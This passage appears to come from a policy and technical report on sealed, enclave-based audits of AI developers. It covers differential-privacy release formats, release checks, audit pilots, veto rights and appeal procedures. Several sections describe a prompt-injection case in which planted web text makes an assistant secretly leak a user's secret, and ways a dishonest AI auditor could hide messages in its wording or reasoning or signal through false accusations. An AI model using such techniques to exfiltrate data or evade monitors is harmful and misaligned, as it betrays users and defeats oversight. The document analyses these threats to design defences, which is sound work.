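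For example, the true count of such events is either 0 or 1, and the noise is often larger than 1. To keep false alarms to 5%, the overseer must ignore every reading below 2.3, but a true count of 1 produces a reading that high only 13.6% of the time.

The problem disappears quickly as breaches become more common. The table gives the chance that a noisy count raises the alarm, with the false alarm rate fixed at 5%.

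| Real breaches | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 8.2% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 13.6% | 36.9% |
| 5 | 8.2% | 59.0% | 96.6% |
| 10 | 13.6% | 96.6% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 96.6% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

At ε = 1, the overseer would almost certainly notice ten breaches but probably miss a single one. The grading script's 412 breaches would be impossible to hide. But the engineer's comment about fixing the script after launch, which is the best evidence of fault in the case, is a single record, so the overseer would probably miss it.

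Designers of these systems regard this as a strength. Lagzdin and Ramage write that even if a developer asked a question designed to single out one user, the statistics would not reveal the answer. In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) exclude questions about individual records, calling them "inherently less compatible with privacy". The same property hinders an overseer looking for one serious incident.

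Raising ε to 5 would remove nearly all of the limit. But differential privacy applies the same bound to every record, so a reader could then detect any innocent customer's record as easily as a culprit's.

### Weights, methods and the training mix

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, describes differential privacy as a way to quantify the risk to people whose information appears in a dataset, but a developer's weights, architecture and training methods are not entries in such a dataset.

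The sentence "The model has 80 layers" would satisfy the definition at ε = 0, even though releasing it would give away part of the design. The definition only compares datasets that differ by one episode, and removing any single episode from the logs would change neither the architecture nor the sentence.

Treating the whole model as the record would make the audit pointless, because the release would have to look nearly the same for any two models, even if one broke the rules and the other did not.

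Facts about the dataset as a whole remain visible too. If 600 of the 10,000 episodes involve spreadsheets, a rival can learn from a noisy count at ε = 1 that spreadsheet work makes up about 6% of the training. *Clio* (2024), in which Anthropic describes a tool for summarising how people use its chatbot, raises a similar concern that aggregated data could reveal sensitive information about a community without exposing any one member.

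Differentially private summaries protect customers' records and individual documents. They could also hide whether the training data included a particular copyrighted book, if the book appears once and each document counts as one record. A copyright holder may be entitled to know that. To protect its other secrets, the developer still has to control the questions and count the bits in each noisy number.

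### Paying mainly for alarms

An overseer with many questions often cares only about the ones with bad answers. The sparse vector technique takes advantage of this. Suppose the plan lists 50 rules and asks, for each one, whether more than 100 of the same 10,000 episodes broke it. *Proving Differential Privacy with Shadow Execution* (2019) sets out the steps:

1. The program adds noise to the threshold of 100 and keeps the result secret.
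2. For each rule, it adds fresh noise to the count, compares that with the noisy threshold, and releases only "above" or "below".
3. It stops once it has released an agreed number of "above" answers.

The total privacy loss depends on how many "above" answers the parties allow, and "below" answers add nothing to it. One episode can change each count by at most 1, and the noise in the shared threshold hides that change across all the "below" answers at once. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) includes a computer-checked proof for a version in which the questions are fixed in advance.

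With a total ε of 1 and one alarm allowed, the standard version adds noise of scale 2 to the threshold and scale 4 to each count. If every count is more than about 40 away from the threshold, all answers up to and including the first alarm will be right at least 95% of the time. If the auditor instead divided the same ε equally among 50 noisy counts, the counts would have to be about 350 away from the threshold for the same reliability, so the count for a rule that nobody broke could appear to exceed it.

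The overseer learns only that the count for one rule was probably above 100. Releasing the count itself uses more ε, and the technique gives no answer for rules after the last permitted alarm. It also doesn't help detect single events, because the limit on detecting one record still applies.

Programmers often get the details of the sparse vector technique wrong. Lyu, Su and Li (2016), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, found that most variants of it were not private. They also found that the exponential mechanism is more accurate when all the questions are known beforehand, as in an agreed audit plan. This mechanism picks items from a list at random, with odds that rise steeply with each item's score. If each rule's score is its number of breaches, the mechanism would probably pick the rules with the most breaches.

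### Protecting bystanders but not targets

Kearns, Roth and colleagues address the single-event problem in *Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (2015). They call ordinary differential privacy "too strong for our purposes" because it protects a terrorist as well as that person's innocent contacts. Their version divides a population into a protected group and a targeted group. It keeps the same formula but compares only datasets that differ in one protected person's data, so it places no limit on what the program may reveal about the targets.

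Their example is a search through a social network. An agency knows one target and can check whether any other person is a target, but each check takes a lot of resources. The private information is who is in contact with whom.

The program first checks the known target's contacts, then the contacts of each new target it finds. When it runs out of contacts to check, it scores everyone else by closeness to the known targets, adds Laplace noise to the scores, and checks people in the noisy order until it finds a target in a separate group. It releases only the list of targets. If it finds k separate groups, the total privacy loss is (k − 1)ε, however many people it has checked.

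Kearns and colleagues tested this on a network of 235,710 film actors with artificial targets. When most targets belonged to one large group, the private search found nearly as many as an ordinary search. It fell further behind when the targets were spread over several groups, because the noisy scores made it take longer to find each new group. In all their tests, a protected person's data could change the odds of any outcome by less than a factor of 2.

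In a sealed audit, the episodes that broke a rule would be the targets and the clean ones would be bystanders. The auditor could then release a decisive log entry in full. It could also check every episode, which Kearns and colleagues rule out in their setting because it would cost too much and because a society may not accept background checks on everyone. A program that checks everyone does not need people's private contacts to guide its search, so it does not need to add noise.

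This depends on knowing who the targets are. Kearns and colleagues assume that each check gives the right answer, but an AI auditor makes mistakes. In the earlier worked example, 49 of 67 alarms were false, so the auditor would have exposed 49 innocent records. A person or a separate program should therefore confirm a breach before its record loses protection. Even a real breach can contain a bystander's data, such as the payroll sheet in one of the 412 episodes, and the auditor would still have to mask that data.

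### Summaries in words

Counts provide information only on questions that someone thought to ask. Several research groups have tried to produce private summaries of large collections of text, mostly to learn how people use chatbots.

Anthropic's Clio was an early attempt at summarising conversations privately. One model summarised each conversation and left out personal details, and a program then grouped similar summaries and dropped the small groups. Another model described each remaining group, and a last one checked the descriptions for private information. These steps gave no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that outsiders could defeat them even in combination. In August 2026 Anthropic, which now calls the tool Anthropic Insights, began a pilot in which outside researchers study its usage data. An outside team that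 tested the tool's privacy could not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the test assumed too weak an attacker.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), from Google, summarizes conversations with a formal privacy guarantee. It groups the conversations using a noisy method, then adds noise to each group's size and drops the groups that come out small. For each sampled conversation, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list. The program counts how often each keyword appears in each group and adds noise to the counts. A model then writes a summary of each group from only the keywords with the highest noisy counts, without access to the conversations. Anything computed from a private release remains equally private, so this last step does not increase ε.

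The guarantee covers one conversation, not everything a user has written, and the loss of quality can be severe. Liu and colleagues compared Urania's topics with those from a similar system that had no formal protection. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, the topics scored 0.723 at the loosest privacy setting and 0.078 at the strictest. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Liu and colleagues suspect that the method systematically drops certain kinds of conversation. That would be a serious fault in an audit, because the overseer is often looking for rare conduct.

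Even the strictest setting is loose by the standard of the single-event limit. Its parts add up to a total ε of about 5, which puts almost no formal limit on detecting one conversation. Practical testing is more reassuring, though the test was not very demanding. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) reports an attack that tried to tell whether a particular conversation was in the data. The attack scored 0.53 against Urania, where 0.5 is guessing, but it scored only 0.58 even against the unprotected system.

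Newer methods lose less quality. Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026), in *CALLIOPE*, have a language model propose topics from noisy keyword counts and then sort the documents into them. They found that Urania's quality fell rapidly at small values of ε, while their own method's quality fell more gradually. However, if the noise leaves no usable keywords, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge. An overseer should watch for this failure, because the resulting list of topics could look sensible even though it is not based on the developer's logs.

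Chen and colleagues' system, SHIP, starts from the questions analysts want answered. It sorts each conversation into categories relevant to those questions, measures how often the categories occur together, and builds an artificial table with similar statistics. An AI agent that saw only this table answered 63% of set questions correctly at ε = 1, on a public collection of about 838,000 chatbot conversations. The agent answered only 6% correctly from Urania's summaries, and 7% when ε was relaxed to 10, so noise was not the main reason for Urania's low score. Its general summaries mostly lacked the facts needed to answer the questions.

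Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may favour SHIP, which they designed for this task. SHIP did badly at reconstructing long sequences of topics within a conversation, so it would be a poor way to report a chain of events. The rows of its table are artificial, so a regulator must never quote one as evidence.

Google now uses these methods for its own research. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies Urania to requests for AI-made images. It also adds multiple-choice questions about each conversation and counts the answers with differential privacy. An auditor could similarly use fixed questions about the rules, along with a general summary to suggest what to ask next time.

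### A noisy number near a legal limit

Suppose a law allows at most 400 breaches in an audited sample of 10,000 episodes, and the overseer receives a noisy count of 401 at ε = 1. If the overseer knows nothing else about the true count, the chance that the developer is within the limit is still more than one in four.

The parties can deal with this by agreeing on a threshold for action in advance. A developer with exactly 400 breaches would get a reading above 402.3 only 5% of the time, so the overseer could act at 403. Turning the reading into a yes or no, or into a coarse score band, uses no extra ε.

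If the law instead sets a limit of 4% for the whole training run, the sample creates more uncertainty than the noise, and even the exact count of 412 would not show whether the run was within the limit.

Noise matters more in small samples because it stays the same size when the sample shrinks. If the auditor finds four breaches in 100 episodes, the count the overseer receives could easily be anything from 1 to 7. The auditor can solve this by reading more episodes, if the developer has them. This does not help with inherently rare events such as security incidents, of which a company might have six in a year.

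The overseer should also expect odd results from innocent developers. If a developer had no breaches, its reading at ε = 1 would round to 2 or more about one time in nine, and to −2 or less equally often. A regulator that published such numbers without explaining the noise could damage a company that had done nothing wrong.

Noisy counts are good evidence for asking a developer to explain a pattern, comparing developers, and checking whether a fix has worked. If the count fell from about 412 to about 20 after the developer corrected the script, noise at ε = 1 could not plausibly explain the change. A fine would need other evidence, because the count doesn't identify a specific breach, date or person.

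### Disputing the number

The developer can count breaches in its own logs. If it finds 399 and the released count is 401, noise is a likely explanation. If the released count is 430, noise almost certainly can't explain the difference, and the two sides must have classified some episodes differently. But the developer can't tell which ones, because the format doesn't reveal individual episodes.

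A developer could abuse the right to request a new reading, though the request itself seems fair. Suppose the true count is 405 and the overseer acts if the reading is 403 or higher. A single reading falls below 403 about 7% of the time. If the developer could demand up to ten readings and keep the lowest, it would avoid action about half the time. Each reading would also use more of the privacy budget, ε. The plan should allow at most one repeat and average the two results.

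The developer can challenge the program as well as the number. In Google's system, a public log records which software may process the data, the values of ε and δ, and how many times the software may use each upload. Outsiders can compare these entries with the published source code. The approved policy does not fix the instructions to the language model, because the privacy guarantee holds for any instructions. In an audit, those instructions define what counts as a breach, so the attestation has to cover them too.

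To settle a dispute about particular episodes, the enclave could encrypt the exact count and a list of the episodes behind it, so that only a court or an agreed expert could read them. The public number would still be differentially private, but customers whose data appears in those episodes would have to trust the court or expert not to disclose it.

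## Checking and approving a release before it leaves

All five formats depend on the release check to stop the auditor from sending anything else. Most of the check's steps are short programs that both sides have read. One step may require the developer to approve the release, which lets it block findings it dislikes.

### The steps in order

The check begins with the simplest step, the format. For the ten-field incident report on the grading script, a short program checks that every field holds a permitted value and rejects the draft if any does not. The auditor can correct a rejected draft, but the overseer must not see how many attempts it made, since a dishonest auditor could use the number as a signal. After, say, three failures, the check releases a standard error message.

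The next step is a scan for secrets and personal data. In an example plan from *Auditor in a Box*, an AI company monitors a customer's chats through an enclave. Fixed code searches the output for personal data and holds back results that concern too few people. A policy check follows, and the company sees only results that pass.

A developer could add its own list of secret terms, such as project names, to the scan. But a developer that listed "grader" could block any report about a grading script. The parties should therefore agree on the final list before the audit, and the scan should mask any listed term it finds without stopping the release. The scan matters most for free text and excerpts, because the developer has already read every option in a closed field.

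The check then subtracts the most the form could reveal, about 33 bits for this report, from the leakage budget. It does this before sending anything, because a crash after sending but before subtracting would leave the release uncounted.

After any approvals, the check holds the release until an agreed time, so that the timing of its arrival carries no information, and then sends both sides the same copy. The developer can see exactly what left the enclave, and neither side can later produce a different version.

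A log can support this last step. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes CORDE, a system for AI agents that handle private data in an enclave. Before any of a user's data leaves, CORDE records the exact contents, the recipient and the stated reason in a log the user can read. If it cannot make the record, it does not send the data. In a test with many calls to outside services, recording added only 0.44% to the agent's running time.

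Such a log makes a leak hard to hide, though it cannot prevent one. The operator could still try to show different logs to different people, so CORDE lets users confirm that they are reading the log the enclave writes to.

### Why the auditor cannot check itself

As in Rowstron's system, text planted in the developer's files can mislead the auditor. Shiina and colleagues showed this problem with an ordinary assistant and invented data. A user told the assistant a secret, asked it to keep the secret, and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a planted instruction to send the secret to an outside address without mentioning it. The assistant sent the secret and told the user only the opening hours.

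An auditor fooled by planted text would probably approve its own draft too. In the demonstration, the log exposed the leak. A second agent inside the enclave then traced the cause and reported it without repeating the secret.

*Auditor in a Box* points out that if the auditor runs on a model with public weights, a developer can practise this attack by testing planted text on its own copy until something works. A private model makes this harder, but then one side has to trust a model it cannot examine.

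Planted text cannot override a short program that only compares a draft with a list of permitted values, so this format check protects the developer's secrets. But the program does not check whether a finding is true, so it will approve a "no breach" that planted text caused the auditor to report.

The auditor might also be dishonest, for example because someone trained it to pass on secrets. It could hide them in its wording or choice of examples. A reader of *Auditor in a Box* described a third possibility, in which the auditor invents a violation only if the developer uses a particular technique. The accusation would fail on appeal, but by then an accomplice would know that the developer uses the technique. The format step would not catch this, because an accusation is a permitted answer.

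An article on Lawfare argues that code has an advantage over human inspectors for verification because all parties can inspect it down to the byte. This is a good reason to trust a short release check, but it doesn't apply to an AI auditor, because nobody can read its weights in the same way.

The auditor and the release check also need separate compartments. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) criticises an existing enclave platform, Cocos AI, because its manifest lists the programs and datasets in a job but not how data may move between them. Programs that share such an enclave could collude or try to send data out. A sealed audit's plan should therefore specify that the auditor can communicate outside the enclave only through the release check.

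### How far rewriting removes hidden messages

If the format allows free text, a second model can rewrite the auditor's words before they leave the enclave. This keeps the meaning but should remove any message hidden in the choice of words.

The research supports this only in part. *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models* (Perry, Gupte and colleagues, 2025) reports that slight changes to a text completely destroy messages hidden by earlier methods, but it also presents new methods meant to survive rewording.

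Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, studied messages carried by the pattern of a model's reasoning instead of its vocabulary. Across four model families and two kinds of reasoning task, these messages survived a strong paraphraser more reliably than keyword-based messages. A paraphraser that took the strategy into account removed much of what remained. Their experiments used chains of thought, but a short audit report would probably leave less room for such patterns.

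Rewriting is therefore worthwhile, but nobody can say how many bits it removes from a given report, so the leakage budget should still count everything the original format allows.

The rewriter also has to preserve the finding. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) prompts a model to replace the wording and structure of a text but keep every fact. If the text gives a figure as "roughly 37%", the rewrite must keep both the value and the uncertainty.

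A message hidden in the choice of facts therefore survives, so the auditor still needs a fixed rule for choosing which episodes to describe.

The rewriter should receive only the draft, not the weights or logs, so that it can leak little beyond what the draft contains. It should leave quotations unchanged so that the overseer can still check them against the developer's commitment.

### Agreement among several auditors

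The reader who described the false accusation also suggested a remedy in which five companies in five countries would each supply an auditor, and only an answer given by a majority would leave the enclave. At least three auditors would have to collude to send a message of their own. A single dishonest auditor could still decide the result when the other four were evenly split.

Voting can also correct honest mistakes. Suppose each auditor detects 90% of breaches and raises a false alarm in 5% of clean cases, as in the earlier worked example. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of five detects 99% of breaches and raises a false alarm in about 0.1% of clean cases. In 1,000 checks with 20 real breaches, about 95% of the alarms would be right, compared with 27% for one auditor. Real models share some mistakes, so the actual improvement would be smaller.

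When breaches are hard to find, a majority vote among auditors is less likely to catch them than a single auditor is. In the AuditBench experiments, an auditor using conversation alone identified a model's hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. If five independent auditors each had that success rate, a majority would find the behaviour only 24% of the time. It is better to let any one auditor raise a suspicion, then have the others vote on the specific evidence it found.

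Requiring all five auditors to agree would be a mistake in most audits. Even if each auditor detected 90% of real breaches, all five would agree on only 59% of them, and one dishonest auditor could block every finding.

### MIRI's cross-checked machines

Rival states may not trust any shared hardware, including an enclave. Cankaya's design for MIRI therefore uses at least three separate groups of machines, with parts from different suppliers. The developer's side trusts one group, the overseer's side trusts another, and a third party trusts a third. All the groups are under guard in the developer's data centre, cut off from other networks, and could fit into as few as three server racks.

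Each group receives the same evidence and works out its own result. The results must match before anything leaves. A mismatch triggers an investigation, although Cankaya does not specify how it would work.

Even matching results could carry a hidden signal, because the overseer's machine might vary the timing or the light pulses with which it sends them. The outgoing link filters these out in three steps:

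1. Equipment controlled by the developer converts the light into an electrical signal and back into fresh light, which removes any irregularities in the original pulses.
2. It sends the new signal in batches or at random times, which hides the original timing.
3. A splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the overseer's machine, which confirms that the developer's equipment changed nothing.

The splitter can be two fused glass fibres, which either side can examine under a microscope. Incoming requests travel over a separate one-way link.

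Exact agreement is hard to achieve with AI models because tiny rounding differences can make the same model give different answers on different chips. Cankaya proposes recording details such as the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests processed together, so that other machines can reproduce the arithmetic exactly. This slows the work down, and it is still unclear how much delay would be acceptable. The design is described in a working paper, and nobody has built the whole system.

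The safeguards have different costs:

| Safeguard | What it guards against | Detail lost | Delay and expense | Findings it may lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed format | Messages hidden in wording | Anything without an option on the form | Very little once the form exists | Breaches nobody anticipated |
| Paraphrase | Many messages hidden in wording | Exact quotations and some nuance | One more model run | Few, if the rewriter keeps every fact |
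| Majority of five auditors | False alarms and signals from one or two auditors | Free text, since no two would write the same words | About five times the computing | Breaches that most of them miss |
| Cross-checked machines and filtered link | Signals from one side's hardware | Anything the machines cannot reproduce exactly | Three sets of hardware, guards and slower processing | Any finding that one machine disputes |

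A domestic regulator can probably manage with a closed format and a second auditor from a different company. The cross-checked machines make sense mainly for a treaty, where a false result or a stolen design could do far more damage.

### The 2024 trial: approval before the run

Programs can carry out most of the release check, but people still have to decide who may approve or stop a release. The best practical evidence comes from two enclave pilots, which tested finished models and did not use an AI auditor.

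The first was OpenMined's trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, which used public stand-ins for the secret files. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the approval process in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. A researcher wrote the test using mock versions of the model and the questions, and attached rules on what could go in and come out. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code and rules without seeing each other's real files. The enclave then ran the test, sent the result only to that researcher, and shut down.

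Both organisations therefore gave their approval before there was a result they could object to. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call, of which computing and file transfers took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. Participants also found that the process showed them too much technical detail. They wanted something like the padlock in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it.

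### The 2026 "double-blind" test of Gemini

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such test with real secrets on both sides. AVERI, a nonprofit that audits AI companies, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unused questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions.

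Under the rules in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the enclave runs code only after both sides have approved it and chosen who will receive the result. A party can hide parts of its code from the other side if software confirms that the hidden parts use only permitted operations, none of which can send data out. The only special power of the party hosting the enclave is that it can switch the enclave off.

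In the paper's overview of the method, only aggregate scores leave the enclave. AVERI received much more, because its staff decrypted and graded the model's answers. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the answers. It had approved the procedure but had no opportunity to redact the result.

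The two sides could not have received the same copy, because the answers would have revealed the secret questions. A sealed audit with secret questions could instead give the developer a hash of the release. In a dispute, the developer could use the hash to check that the overseer had presented the original version.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report with written observations and some small-scale figures, and that nobody published a safety score. The public learned that the method could work with a commercial model, but not how safe the model was. AVERI took no payment for the work.

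Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* by Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), says that the parties can cryptographically verify that each side's material stays private. The technical report describes two limits on this verification. Gemini relied on proprietary Google code that the team could not replace in time, so AVERI could not have all of it inspected or restricted to permitted operations. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly from its public source code.

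Google's role was a further weakness. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer do not collude. Here the cloud provider was Google, the developer's own company, and its services also signed and checked the attestation. AVERI therefore had to trust Google more than if an unrelated company had run the enclave.

As in 2024, the main obstacle was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review. *Cove*, an open-source framework for audits with several parties, could reduce the technical part of that work. It combines attested steps that the parties can reuse, whereas existing systems tend to require a new protocol for each audit, with trust established from scratch. In a sealed audit, the auditor, the scan and the rewriter could each be one of these steps, so replacing the scan might not require reviewing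 everything else. So far, Cove's developers have demonstrated it on a confidential benchmark, which is simpler than an investigation by an AI agent.

### Veto, redaction and delay

Bluemke and colleagues compare joint control over information to a safe-deposit box that needs several keys. Each party's approval acts as a key, and in both pilots the parties gave their approval before the test began. If the developer can withhold approval until it has read the finding, it can suppress bad news.

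A veto over the plan is easier to defend, because the developer does not yet know what the audit will find, but it can still prevent oversight altogether. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic declined to give the UK's institute the model for testing before its September 2026 release, although it gave access to similar US organisations. A voluntary scheme offers no remedy for such a refusal, whereas the European Commission can impose a fine.

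A secret veto over results makes the whole record misleading. Suppose 10 of 100 audits find a breach and developers block eight of those findings. An overseer that knows only about the 92 released results would see two breaches and estimate the breach rate at about 2% instead of 10%.

If the overseer can see which audits a developer blocked, the veto becomes much less useful for hiding breaches. Suppose developers block eight audits that found breaches and three clean ones that would have revealed real secrets. A breach would then be behind 73% of the blocked audits, so a block would be a good reason to investigate. This would be unfair to the three innocent developers, who need a way to protect a secret without blocking the finding.

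The developer can have a limited right to redact the findings. The two sides can mark the sensitive fields before the audit, and the developer can later remove the contents of those fields but not the verdict, the rule or the model's version. This right is much narrower than the one in OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements with outside evaluators, which let the companies redact confidential information in general. If the developer removes an entry, the form should show that it did.

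Giving the developer only the right to delay a finding works for information that is sensitive only for a short time, such as a security flaw the developer can fix within days. The overseer should learn immediately that a finding exists and when the details will arrive. Without a maximum delay, the developer could hold the finding until it is too late to block the model's launch. The maximum also has to be shorter than any legal reporting deadline the finding might trigger.

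For a regulator, the best combination is probably to give the developer a say in the plan but no veto over the result, with narrow redaction and a short delay for security flaws. Between rival states, some veto may be unavoidable. In Cankaya's design, for example, either side's machine can stop a release by disagreeing.

### Telling a blocked finding from no finding

If an enclave sends a message only when it finds a breach, silence could mean that the model is clean, that the machine failed or that someone blocked the finding. The simplest solution is to require a release of the same form on a fixed schedule, such as every Monday at nine. Each release carries a number and a signature, so the overseer notices if one is missing.

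A yes-or-no form would need five possible entries: breach, no breach, unsure, error and withheld. The release check, not the developer, should enter "withheld" whenever a required approval has not arrived by the deadline. If the parties use the ten-field report, the enclave should send all ten fields even when there is nothing to report, marking unused fields "not applicable". Otherwise, an outsider watching the network could tell from the size of the message that there was something to report that week.

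A weekly release with five possible entries has six possible outcomes, counting a missing release, so it can reveal up to 2.6 bits a week, or 134 bits a year. That alone exceeds the 128-bit budget in the earlier example. Releasing every two weeks would halve the total to 67 bits.

A schedule makes a missing release noticeable, but whoever hosts the enclave can still prevent a release by switching the enclave off. Shiina and colleagues acknowledge that users may be unable to tell deliberate concealment from a crash, and they make the service provider responsible for keeping the records available. A sealed audit could likewise make the developer responsible, giving it two days to repeat a missing audit on the same committed files. If no release arrives by then, the overseer would treat the audit as failed.

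## Contesting a finding and moving to fuller disclosure

A release can arrive on time, in the agreed form and with a valid signature, and still be wrong. A developer may dispute an accusation, an overseer may doubt a clean result, and a court or the public may want to test both parties' claims.

### What each challenger can see

The developer holds the files but may not know how the auditor interpreted them. If the auditor reports only a yes, the developer might have to search all 10,000 sampled episodes for the ones that counted against it. The overseer has neither the files nor the auditor's reasoning. A court also starts with neither but can order people to produce them. The public depends on what others choose to publish.

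| Format | Developer, who also has the files | Overseer, who has only the release | Court or public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary verdict | The question and the answer, but not which episodes counted | The question and the answer | A court can demand the reasons; the public may learn only that an audit took place |
| Severity score | The score and the rubric, but not why the auditor chose each level | The score and the rubric | A court can have someone else apply the rubric; the public may see a broad band |
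| Structured incident report | Entries to compare with its own logs | Entries to compare with each other and with earlier reports | A court can read every entry; the public sees those marked public |
| Redacted excerpts | The whole passage, including the masked parts | The visible text, with proof that nobody altered it | A court can look behind the masks; the public may get a paraphrase or nothing |
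| Differentially private summary | The exact count, if it classifies episodes as the auditor did | The noisy count | The noisy count, unless a court orders more |

The developer's problem is easily solved if the enclave sends it a note explaining which episodes the auditor counted and why. The developer already knows its own secrets, and the enclave can encrypt the note so that only the developer can read it, so this reveals nothing to a rival. The note can leave out any secret test questions.

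A guilty developer learns from the note what the auditor has found. The developer cannot change its committed logs unnoticed, but its staff could delete emails that nobody loaded into the enclave. Before the note goes out, the overseer should therefore order the developer to preserve its records.

An overseer that doubts a clean result has less information with which to contest it, because "no breach" doesn't show where the auditor might have gone wrong. In Cankaya's treaty design, the developer keeps its records and the overseer keeps their hashes. At any later date, the overseer can pick records at random and have newer software examine them, so a developer that cheated would have to fool detection methods that do not exist yet. A developer that cannproduce a record matching its hash fails the challenge outright.

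Rechecking cases at random is a slow way to find a rare mistake, though. In the earlier worked example, two of the 933 cases that passed were really breaches, and a random recheck of 100 would include at least one of them only about one time in five. It is better to have a different auditor recheck the cases the original auditor found hardest to decide. The overseer can also mix invented breaches into the sample without telling the developer or the auditor which ones. If the auditor misses four out of ten of these, its clean results deserve much less trust.

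### An appeal inside the enclave

The auditor-in-a-box prototype from 2026 has a procedure for a party that believes the auditor has flagged it by mistake:

1. The flagged party gets a fixed period in which to respond.
2. It can offer a small correction to its data, such as fixing a typing error that set off the alarm. Or it can propose a follow-up question, such as whether the name of a public figure is really the name of an internal product.
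3. The enclave tests the correction or asks the question, using instructions that both sides have signed. The flagged party therefore can't use the appeal to smuggle data out, and the other side can't use it to widen the inquiry.
4. If the appeal succeeds, the enclave adds an entry to a public ledger that nobody can erase, with a summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name."
5. The ledger also records failed appeals and rejected questions, so a party that keeps trying until something works leaves a trail.

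The designers argue that if a flag is mistaken, some fact must show that it is wrong. Only an innocent party would have such a fact, and it would have every reason to supply it. The designers conclude that they can make the auditor more sensitive and let appeals remove the extra false alarms.

Accurate appeals would make the remaining alarms much more reliable. In the worked example, only 18 of 67 alarms were right. If appeals cleared 90% of the false alarms and mistakenly cleared 10% of the real ones, about five false alarms and 16 real ones would remain. The share of alarms that were right would rise from 27% to 77%.

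But a clearing fact may exist that the developer cannot produce. The developer may have overwritten the log, or the fact may lie outside its systems, as when a customer gave permission by telephone. And if the fact is a negative, such as that nobody at the company knew what a script was doing, there is unlikely to be a file that proves it.

Other disputes are about what the rule means. Suppose a script takes points off whenever the model's private reasoning exceeds a set length. The developer and the auditor could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the script rewards the reasoning "on its content". More evidence would not settle that, so a person has to decide. The same auditor might also misread the follow-up question the same way it misread the original evidence.

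A guilty developer can sometimes make a flag disappear. In the invented case of the grading script, deleting the line that subtracts points would remove the flag but would not prove innocence. The enclave should therefore test any correction on a copy and keep the original. The developer should also have to show, from a record it committed to before the audit, that the corrected version is the true one.

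Because the prototype uses an open model, a developer can evade the ledger by testing corrections on its own copy, as it could with planted text, and submitting only the one that works. The ledger would then show a single successful appeal, just as it would for an honest mistake. The designers suggest picking one of several models at random when the audit runs, as a defence against planted instructions. That would help here too, because a correction that works on one model may not work on the others.

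The ledger's summaries are also free text that anyone can read, and six tokens could carry about 100 bits. Choosing one reason from a standard list of eight would reduce that to 3 bits.

When the designers released the prototype, no hostile party had seriously tried to break it, and the online demonstration let one person sign in as both sides. Their argument is strongest for narrow factual mistakes that a committed record can settle, and a failed appeal about anything else should not count as proof of guilt.

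### Knowing the gist of an accusation

Courts have dealt with a related problem in terrorism cases, where a government wants to rely on evidence it will not show the suspect. The European Court of Human Rights considered this in *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), which concerned foreign nationals the UK had detained without charge. The tribunal that heard their appeals saw all the evidence, but the detainees saw only the open part. A special advocate read the rest and argued on each detainee's behalf, but generally could not speak to the detainee after reading it.

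The court held that this could be fair only if the detainees knew enough to give the advocate useful instructions, a minimum that lawyers call the gist. An allegation that someone had attended a training camp at a stated place between stated dates was specific enough, because an innocent person could offer an alibi without knowing who had supplied the information. General assertions were not enough if the decision rested mainly on secret evidence.

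Nine detainees had admissible complaints on this point. Five lost because the open allegations included details such as dated meetings with named suspects. Two won because the open case contained little more than the claim that they belonged to extremist groups. The other two also won because, although they had seen evidence about the movement of money or fundraising through fraud, the evidence linking the money to terrorism stayed secret. A sealed audit could have the same flaw if a release showed that a script subtracted points but withheld the evidence that this had affected the model's training.

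Later in 2009, nine judges of the House of Lords applied the rule in AF (No 3), a case about control orders, which restricted suspects' movements without imprisoning them. The judges held that suspects must know the gist of the case against them, however strong the secret evidence is. Lord Hoffmann agreed only because the Strasbourg ruling bound the UK. He thought the ruling was wrong, since evidence that looks irrefutable to an experienced tribunal is seldom refuted. Lord Phillips pointed out that a judge often cannot tell when the suspect has an innocent explanation, and that people resent losing a case they had no chance to answer.

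The special advocates in AF (No 3) agreed with an earlier judge that they could test whether secret evidence was reliable and consistent but, without the suspect's instructions, could not supply an explanation that only the suspect knew. A second AI auditor in the enclave would have the same limitation, so it cannot replace the developer's own reply.

By this standard, even a one-word verdict can give the gist if the question is specific. If the auditor answers yes to "Did the reward in run B depend on the text of the model's private reasoning?", the developer knows what to rebut. The developer learns very little from a severity score of 4 unless it knows how the levels are defined. A noisy count indicates the scale of the accusation but identifies no particular case for the developer to rebut. Among the formats that quote no evidence, the incident report comes closest to the training camp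 example, because it can include the rule, the model, the dates and the conduct.

These judgments are only a guide for AI audits, because they concerned people's liberty and a company facing a fine has less at stake. The suspects had also never seen the evidence, whereas a developer owns most of it.

### Acting on evidence the regulator has never seen

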